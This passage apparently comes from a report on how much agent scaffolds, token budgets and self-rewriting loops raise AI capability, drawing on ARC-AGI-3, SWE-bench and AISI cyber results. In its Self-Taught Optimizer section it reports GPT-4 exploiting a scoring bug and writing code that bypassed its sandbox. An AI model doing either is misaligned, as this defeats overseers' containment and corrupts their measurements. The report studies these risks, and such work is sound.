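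| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider scaffold | Gap in points | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
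| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best run from each column. When both columns use the same setting, the gap is smallest at "max" and more than twice as large at "low".

With the provider scaffold, the reasoning setting hardly matters, probably because a model with memory has to work out a game only once. Without memory, the model has to redo much of that work on every move, so more reasoning per move helps it catch up. The cheapest standard run cost more than the most expensive provider run.

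The bottom row is harder to explain. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the provider scaffold has no reasoning to retain, yet the gap is still more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the scaffold handles history, would have to account for it. "None" also unexpectedly beat "low" under the standard scaffold. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately thinks more in its visible reply, which the standard scaffold can carry forward, but ARC Prize did not test this.

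### Claude Opus 5 and the custom scaffolds

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in the official test. NVIDIA then reported a score of 100% with the same model, using AVO, an agent it had built to optimise the low-level programs that run on its chips. Amazon's Strands team reported a similar result, also with Opus 5, in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

The rise from 30% to 100% reflects a change of games as well as a change of scaffold. Both companies used the 25 public games, while the foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard. Under the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). Anthropic released Opus 5 four months after the public games appeared, so the model may have seen material about them in training. NVIDIA itself warns against treating the difference as AVO's contribution, partly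 because it used a different reasoning setting.

Neither company reports giving the model rules or solutions for particular games. NVIDIA supplied each board as text and listed the available actions without describing their effects, though it borrowed ideas for its interface from VISTA, an earlier scaffold for ARC-AGI-3. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck.

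The Strands scaffold has only general tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. Its design comes from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The scaffold writes every board and action to a log, and the model searches the log with code. Fox and colleagues found that the same coding agent scored 18 points higher on average with the log than without it. The same group at Duke University had developed an early version on three of the public games, so the design was not entirely independent of the benchmark.

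Other high scores depend on more specific help. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. The ARC Prize Foundation published a "harness" that scores 100% by replaying human moves, to show that a scaffold can contain the answers.

### One frozen model, six scaffolds

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a cleaner comparison because several teams ran it on the public games at its highest reasoning setting. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write a program that predicts how the game will respond to each action. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared a similar "verification" scaffold with one that asked only for a written description of the game. Both scaffolds let the model run code.

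| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold (OpenAI's test) | 13.3% |
| Official scaffold with retained reasoning and compaction (OpenAI) | 38.3% |
| Codex, an ordinary coding agent (Zeng and colleagues) | 62.3% |
| Codex with a written description of the game (Rodionov) | 96.0% |
| Schema (Zeng and colleagues) | 96.7% |
| Codex with a program checked against past moves (Rodionov) | 98.8% |

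These are mostly single runs by different teams under somewhat different rules, so small gaps mean little. The large gaps suggest that forgetting explains only part of Sol's low official score. Fixing the memory added 25 points, and the best scaffolds added about 60 more with files, code and better instructions.

Schema beat ordinary Codex by 34 points here, whereas the complete coding scaffolds in the previous section usually scored within 10 or 15 points of one another. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to use that understanding. In their test of Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games, removing any one of Schema's main parts cut the score from 72.9% to between 52.4% and 62.3%.

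The most valuable part of the scaffold was a check on every move. The scaffold compares what happens with the prediction of a program that the model wrote itself, and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. An agent playing LS20 without that check wrongly assumed that it could use a refuelling station twice. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. This fits the reliability argument well.

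However, Rodionov's simpler scaffold did almost as well as Schema with the same model. It did not require a prediction program or replay checks, although the model could still write small scripts. It prompted the model to explain what had gone wrong after a failed attempt, and to consider what it might be missing if it had been stuck for a while. Much of Schema's advantage over ordinary Codex may therefore come from keeping the model organised and persistent, and less from the prediction program and replay checks.

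### Earlier and smaller models

GPT-5.5's 0.43% also greatly understated what a scaffold could get from it. The highest public-game scores from these studies for models of roughly that generation are all more than 50 times the official ones:

| Model | Official score, semi-private games | With a custom scaffold, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 42.4% (Fox and colleagues) |
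| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | 53.7% (Rodionov) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 82.0% (Rodionov) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 86.1% (Zeng and colleagues) |

The official score for Opus 4.8 comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The columns cover different games, so the effect of the scaffolds is smaller than it looks. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out before ARC Prize released the games, so they are much less likely than the later models to have been trained on them.

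The scaffolds were also cheap. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on release day, Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with the company's scaffold, for $1,005. The bare model had scored 0.25% for $8,900. Symbolica said its scaffold was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, disagreed in the discussion under lairv's post *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, citing the scaffold's prompts.

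Memory and code tools do not always lead to a high score. In May, OpenClaw had both and scored only 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. The entry does not name the underlying model.

The underlying model still mattered a great deal. Rodionov ran four scaffolds on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two reasoning settings. The average score across scaffolds rose from 34% for GPT-5.4 at the lower setting to 73% for GPT-5.5 at the higher one. For any given model and setting, the best scaffold beat the worst by only 5 to 14 points.

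The same pattern appears in a single game, BP35. Opus 4.6 scored zero on it with both the official scaffold and the early Duke scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.07% and 24.67%, depending on Rodionov's scaffold and the reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game when given only the written description.

Small open models also improved, in a competition that runs them offline on hidden games. Tufa Labs, the company leading in June, ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and let it write Python as it played. ARC Prize reports that, in the team's experience, hand-crafted tools made the model worse. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. For comparison, ARC Prize's *Results* lists autumn scores of 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.82% for the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

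Scaffolding does not account for all of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a larger Qwen model on a single GPU. The team had pruned and retrained the model to make it fit, and one of its two chosen entries used weights from further reinforcement learning. Even so, a group with modest equipment could run these systems, and the rules require prize-winners to publish their code.

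### Hidden ability or new ability?

One reading of these results is that the models could already play the games and the test failed to show it. The best support for this is OpenAI's experiment, because the two settings gave Sol no new tools and no information about the games, only better access to what it had already seen and thought. Human testers remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the official scaffold put the model at a disadvantage they didn't have.

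*DiG-bench* (2026), a related benchmark, provides similar evidence. To test how much of the difficulty was visual and spatial, it rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these versions, though its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.40%. But short strings also take up far less room than 4,096-square boards, so the model may have retained more of each game. The rewritten games were also not exact copies of the originals.

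The other reading is that the model and scaffold together had an ability the model lacked on its own. ARC Prize treats the standard scaffold as a fair test because it gives the model all the information it needs and lets the model decide what to write down. On this view, keeping track of a long task is part of intelligence, so a scaffold that does it for the model supplies part of that intelligence.

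The coding scaffolds fit this second reading better than OpenAI's two settings do. On level 5 of LS20, Opus 4.8 had already written a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves. The model took 233 actions to finish the level without Schema's search tool and 65 with it. It had worked out the rules but was poor at planning a route, and the tool made up for this with ordinary search software, which human testers did not have.

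If the test hid the ability, repairing the scaffold should produce one large jump, and further work on it should add little. If the scaffold supplies new abilities, better designs could keep producing jumps. Sol's results partly support both readings, since the gain continued well after its memory was repaired. But GPT-6 Astra then reached 99.9% on harder games with only retained reasoning and compaction, which had taken Sol to 38.3%. Astra therefore did not need in September what the coding scaffolds had supplied to Sol in July.

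The scaffolds therefore had a real but short lead. Symbolica got 36% from Opus 4.6 in March, and a new model reached 30% under the official scaffold only in July, though on harder games. Four months is a long time if the ability is dangerous. METR's experience with its own scaffolds suggested a similar lead.

### Games and dangerous work

The foundation chose these games because ordinary people can finish them in minutes. The scaffolds raised models from very poor play to roughly human level or better, but at a task that needs no expertise. Success at LS20 is therefore weak evidence about whether scaffolds could give models a pivotal ability, which would require work that few people can do.

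The games are also unusually forgiving. They have fixed rules, every action immediately produces a new board, and finishing a level proves that the agent got it right. The agent can restart a level after failing. An attacker breaking into a company's network gets much less reliable feedback, and the defenders may change the system in response. A prediction program like Schema's could go out of date while the agent was still testing it. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

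The memory fault could affect tests of dangerous abilities more directly. OpenAI had seen it before, on another public benchmark whose scaffold also dropped the model's reasoning. Any long task tested this way, including one that matters for safety, could produce a misleadingly low score. Products like Codex already retain reasoning and compact their history, so an attacker who starts from one of them would gain nothing from fixing this fault.

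## Estimates pooled across benchmarks, years and computing budgets

A 60-point gain on puzzle games is hard to compare with a 9-point gain on software bugs. Some researchers have looked for a common unit, and others have pooled thousands of results to estimate how much of the variation comes from scaffolds and how much from models. In some of these estimates scaffolds matter more than models, and in others they matter little, largely because the estimates measure different things.

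### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training compute as the common unit. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher score.
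4. Divide. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

The estimates come from scores in published papers, not new experiments, so most are only lower bounds. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's.

Their only estimate for an agent scaffold is for Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them, reflect on failures and search through the resulting tree of possibilities. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 10 times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a 10-fold increase in training compute. But LATS considers five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option,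 so it can make up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls, while an ordinary prompt needs one.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, using LATS instead of ReAct improves the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because they fitted a line to only two data points. The same kind of straight-line estimate for another technique gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute.

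Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Any training involved usually cost less than 1% of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures became a common argument for taking scaffolds seriously, but many of the techniques involve fine-tuning. The ones below do not:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in running cost |
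|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | About 2 on two tests, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 or more on several tests | Up to 10 times |
| LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Drawing 1,000 times as many samples from AlphaCode, a coding model | Over 100 | About 1,000 times |

All four save training compute by using more compute when the model runs. People outside the leading companies can do this, but they need the extra compute for every task.

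A large gain can also mean that bigger models hardly score higher on a particular test, so matching even a modest improvement takes an enormous amount of extra training. The figure for chain of thought is probably too high because Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made scaling up look less effective than it is. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got much smaller gains.

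The measure does not work for most agent scaffolds. A bare model cannot run code or browse the web, and no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most of the agents they described, and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

### What later agent work added to GPT-4

METR made a comparison of this kind in March 2024, giving 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web service or repairing a faulty server, to a series of agents built on GPT-4. The simplest scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. With that scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

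METR then tried to improve the agent while keeping the June model. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second model to choose among them. Success rose to 38%, but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant. Part of the increase may also have come from training, because the second model was a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

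The gap between post-training and scaffolding is probably somewhat exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the raw model, which may explain part of its low score. METR also thought that better results might be possible on dangerous tasks, which OpenAI had probably not optimised for, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Still, the study is early evidence that once a company has trained a model to act as an agent, about a year of competent work on the scaffold adds much less than that training did. AutoGPT and a public version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

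### Scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard

Scaffolds did better on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, where many teams were competing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracked SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop and for the strongest agent with the best scaffold available at each date.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For a time, the best agent built on the previous generation of models outperformed a new model in the simple loop, so a good scaffold improved results on this test more than a new generation of models did.

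By late 2025 the two lines had started to converge. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or developers had not yet built scaffolds for the newest models. The controlled comparisons from 2026 favour the first explanation for ordinary coding work, since minimal and elaborate scaffolds scored about the same even on difficult tasks. The original gap may also have been somewhat inflated, because AISI compared one plain loop with the best of many competing scaffolds, and the top score in a competition usually reflects some luck and tuning for the test.

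Pooling the whole leaderboard makes scaffolds look as important as models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the best and worst scores typically differed by 15.6 points when several teams submitted the same model in different scaffolds, and by 12.0 points when the same scaffold was submitted with different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds, and the number of tasks it solved ranged from 168 to 317 out of 500.

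But the entries differ in more than their scaffolds. In five cases a team submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, and the scores typically differed by 27 tasks, or 5.4 points. In one case they differed by 116 tasks. A team may have updated its scaffold between submissions or allowed more attempts per task, and the leaderboard's labels would not show either change.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the two influences with a method from educational testing. In this method, the chance that a run solves a task depends on

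ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = model + scaffold + pairing − difficulty

where *P* is the probability of success and each term on the right is a number estimated from the data. The pairing term allows for a model and scaffold that work unusually well or badly together. Across 166 runs, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairings for 9%.

The 38% is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and nobody uses either one elsewhere, there is no way to tell from the data how much each contributed, so the split depends mostly on the method's assumptions. Bulut repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The scaffold's share fell to 14% and the model's rose to 81%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line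 tasks, the scaffold's share was 8% and the model's was 88%.

The 14% estimate is imprecise because there were so few runs, and its uncertainty range is 2% to 39%. A small share of the variance also does not necessarily mean a small effect. Bulut's estimates imply that a scaffold one standard deviation above average would raise the chance of success on a task from 50% to about 72%, while a model one standard deviation above average would raise it to about 91%. The scaffold's share is small partly because the models differ so much, and it would be larger if the models were equally strong.

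### The price-performance regression

Contrary to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold let a model reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

Their data covered 18 models. On most benchmarks, the leaderboard had run models both in a general-purpose scaffold and in a specialist one built for that benchmark. The basic regression was

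ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)) = benchmark + *β* × ln(cost) + error

where *A* is accuracy and *β* measures how much accuracy rises with spending. The benchmark term allows for some tests being harder than others. This explained about 52% of the variation, after a correction for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added either a separate term for each model or a separate term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the fit more.

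This estimate can differ from the controlled experiments partly because the regression compares accuracy at a given cost. A scaffold that solves the same tasks for a tenth of the money counts as a large improvement, although it adds nothing to what the model can do with an unlimited budget. Vats and Golev's coding scaffolds, for example, had similar pass rates but used very different numbers of tokens. Those results would show a large scaffold effect in a price-performance regression but a small one in a comparison of pass rates.

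How much a scaffold appears to help also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared most scaffolds with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They point out that scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Even the baseline they used is weak on some tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists the leaderboard's scores on a short version of SWE-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% with the general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. Gaps this large resemble the earlier ones where a scaffold lacked something basic.

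The regression also fits scaffolds more flexibly than models. Most specialist scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so the regression can fit a different scaffold effect for each benchmark, but it has only one term per model across all of them. If a model is good at science and bad at operating a browser, the difference becomes unexplained error. This makes the models look less important than they are.

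Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard without adjusting for price. They found about even odds on whether models or scaffolds contribute more to overall differences in ability, but an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they suit. This fits Arjmandi's result, in which a scaffold improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, while the average hardly changed.

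Settling the matter would take more scaffolds, each tested with many of the same models, rather than more tasks of the same kind. Six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks have only two scaffolds, and the other three have three. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an infinite number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A scaffold's share of the variance therefore has no single value. It was 1.5% in the Corral experiments, which compared two similar loops, and 38% on a leaderboard that mixed hundreds of differences. How much a good scaffold can improve one strong model, and how much that costs, matters more for catastrophic risk.

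### Performance as a curve over tokens

Some of the difference between scaffolds disappears when agents have more time. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol designed electronic circuits in five scaffolds. Success rates ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours and from 80% to 86% after six, when the gap was three tasks out of 50. The better scaffolds had mostly helped the model succeed sooner. The best and worst of five model configurations were still 54 points apart after six hours.

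This suggests testing a system at many budgets instead of one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did so at AISI with a single simple ReAct scaffold. They gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, compacted long histories, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. For each attempt they recorded the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. If attempt *i* reached the score *s*ᵢ after *k*ᵢ tokens, the average score at a budget of *t* tokens is

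*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ, summed over the attempts with *k*ᵢ ≤ *t*

where *N* is the number of all attempts, including failures. The result is a curve that shows what an evaluator would have reported after stopping at any given budget. How much the curve rises beyond the usual stopping point depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
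|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. Evaluators already allow a lot of tokens on the two software tests, so the small gains there do not mean that tokens are useless. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

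Part of the benefit comes from help that a real user might not have. In half of the attempts, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. In the attempts without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues still gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks.

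More computing does not always help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons when models were set to reason more. In the circuit experiment, agents on the three lower reasoning settings gained nothing after the first two hours. On the lowest setting, every agent that failed had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour, so the remaining time was of little use to it.

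Tokens can also replace training compute only up to a point. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on difficult science questions. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with the full amount reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which does not match the two token counts.) In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

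Newer models keep improving up to larger token budgets than older ones did. In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. By 2026, some tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber exercises needed as many as 50 million tokens, and about 8% were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models large budgets, the newer ones solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, succeeded more consistently.

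This complicates the idea that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. They may need fewer instructions and less outside planning, since they have learned in training to supply these themselves. But they can also make good use of far more tokens, so a scaffold that just lets them keep working becomes more valuable. Such a scaffold can be very simple, as AISI's was.

### Converting the gain into months

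AISI's cyber results can be used to express the value of extra tokens in months of model progress. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of frontier models, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

A rise from 2 to 14 hours is a factor of 7, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings. The Decoder's news report on AISI's study gives the recent doubling time at the smaller budget as 67 to 91 days. At that rate, 2.8 doublings take 188 to 255 days, so the extra tokens produced about the same gain as six to eight months of new models.

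The answer depends a good deal on which rate of progress the calculation uses. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.7 months, based on models from late 2024 to February 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives 3.6 months for a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that its original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months.

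| Rate of progress | Doubling time | Value of going from 2 to 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, recent models, cyber | 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 months |
| METR, November 2026, mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| AISI, late 2024 to February 2026, cyber | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| METR, 2019 to 2025, mostly software | About 7 months | 20 months |

The top row is the best match because it uses the same tasks, the same success rate (METR's horizons are usually for 50%) and the most recent models. The table also shows why the same technical gain is now equivalent to less time than it used to be. When new models arrive faster, they catch up sooner with an old model that has good scaffolding.

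The 14-hour estimate is rough. AISI's longest task in this suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the estimate extends a fitted curve slightly past the tasks AISI had. Earlier, in May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all. But a moderate error would not change the conversion much. If the true horizon were 12 hours, the gain would still be worth about six to eight months.

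Newer models also gain more from the larger budget. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, and The Decoder reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget. If this continues, extra tokens will become increasingly useful to people who have the newest models, and an attacker who stays with an old one will fall behind faster.

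### What this implies for "cheap"

AISI's cyber result came from a simple scaffold, but lengthening the horizon sevenfold took 20 times as many tokens, or nearly three times as many for each doubling. At the 2025 prices in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper, 50 million input tokens would cost $62.50 with GPT-5 and $750 with Claude Opus 4.1. Output tokens cost several times more, but a long run consists mostly of input because the scaffold resends the history to the model at every step. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the bill.

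An ordinary person could afford one such attempt. A thousand attempts at the same prices would cost between $62,500 and $750,000, which a criminal group or a small company might be able to pay but a hobbyist probably couldn't. The cost of the largest evaluations is becoming a problem even for governments. Some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and AISI describes the cost as a practical difficulty for many evaluators.

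Spending more on each attempt also eventually becomes inefficient. AISI calculated the cost per success on difficult cyber challenges at different budgets. The cost fell at first, because very short runs hardly ever succeed, and then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it could not solve. Someone with a reliable verifier would do better to stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start again.

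A better scaffold can lower these costs. If the largest savings Gundlach and colleagues report applied to a dangerous task, a group that could afford one attempt could make a hundred. But those savings are relative to a general-purpose scaffold that performs poorly on some tests, so an attacker who already uses a good coding agent should expect smaller savings.

Gundlach and colleagues equate a hundredfold saving with about two years of progress, assuming that the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of model ability falls by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, new models would match the saving in about 13 months.

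Much of the fall in cost comes from switching to newer, more efficient models. Someone who keeps using the same model benefits only from cheaper hardware and price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of o3. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a result that costs $750 today would cost about $10 in a year, but mostly for people who switch to a newly trained model.

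## Scaffolds that rewrite themselves and large teams of agents

Human engineers designed nearly all the scaffolds behind these estimates. But a scaffold is ordinary code, and language models write code well, so a model can also rewrite its own scaffold. If the new scaffold makes the model better at rewriting scaffolds, the gains could compound. In the most worrying version of the scaffolding thesis, this loop is cheap and keeps improving the scaffold until a frozen model gains a dangerous ability.

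### How the loop works

Most of these systems follow the same steps:

1. Run the current scaffold on a set of test tasks and record the scores and logs.
2. Show a model the logs and the scaffold's code, and ask what went wrong and what change would help.
3. Make the change, which produces a new version of the scaffold.
4. Run the new version on the tasks.
5. Keep it if it scores better, then start again.

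In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, the same model does the tasks and proposes changes to the scaffold, while its weights and the scoring program stay fixed. Careful versions also hold out some tasks, as *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does, to check that the gains are not limited to the tasks used to improve the scaffold.

A loop like this can improve at every round and still have a ceiling. If the first round adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 units. If each round added 105% as much as the last, there would be no ceiling. The risk from such a loop therefore depends on whether better scaffolds speed up the search for improvements by more than it slows as the easy ones run out.

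### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early version of the loop. They started with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code. If *D* is a set of tasks, each with a scoring function *u* and a starting solution *s*, and *L* is the model, the quality of an improver *I* is its average score:

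*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Each round is then *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*), where the old improver receives its own code as the code to improve and *û* as the score to raise.

The main task was like predicting whether a light will be on, given the positions of ten switches. The light shows whether an odd number of switches in a hidden subset are on, but it is sometimes wrong. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five other problems without further changes, though the margins varied widely. It scored 75.1% on a logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, and 22.1% on a problem about placing facilities, compared with 20.6%.

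With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the average score fell as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, but only 12% of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Sometimes most of its changes were harmful, and the loop settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which stopped further progress. The same loop improved GPT-4's results and worsened those of the other two models because of differences in their training.

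Zelikman and colleagues also saw the loop exploit a bug in their scoring code, which gave one solution an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. In 0.42% of 10,000 attempts, GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed the sandbox meant to contain it, usually with a comment about efficiency.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on coding benchmarks. Their system also keeps every version that can still edit code, including mediocre ones. It picks the next version to modify with a probability proportional to

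σ(10(*α* − 0.5)) / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the version's score, *n* is the number of working versions already descended directly from it, and σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. High scorers are therefore favoured, but so are versions that nobody has developed yet. This helped, because the line that led to the best agent twice fell below its parent's score on the way.

The first agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a crude file editor. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agent gave itself finer editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose among them.

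The gains carried over to other models. The final scaffold scored 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 23% for the original scaffold, and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19%. It also raised the score on Polyglot, a separate coding benchmark, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The Polyglot result suggests that the gains didn't come only from exploiting SWE-bench's hidden tests, which the model that diagnosed failures could see.

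But OpenHands, a scaffold written by human programmers, had already done as well, scoring 51% with the same model on the same 200 tasks. The starting scaffold was also poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with it, but scores 52.8% on the full benchmark with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Choosing a good simple scaffold would therefore have produced most of the jump from 19% to 59.5%.

To test whether improvements compounded, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, so that earlier improvements could not help produce later ones. Progress then tapered off quickly. This is evidence that the gains built on one another, but the full system also cost more than twice as much to run ($22,000 against $10,000), so extra computing may explain part of its lead. The researchers accept that the underlying model limits the system.

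### Where later loops level off

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what to change. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system can rewrite that procedure too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors that choose versions by how productive their descendants are, or rewrite their tools in the middle of a task.

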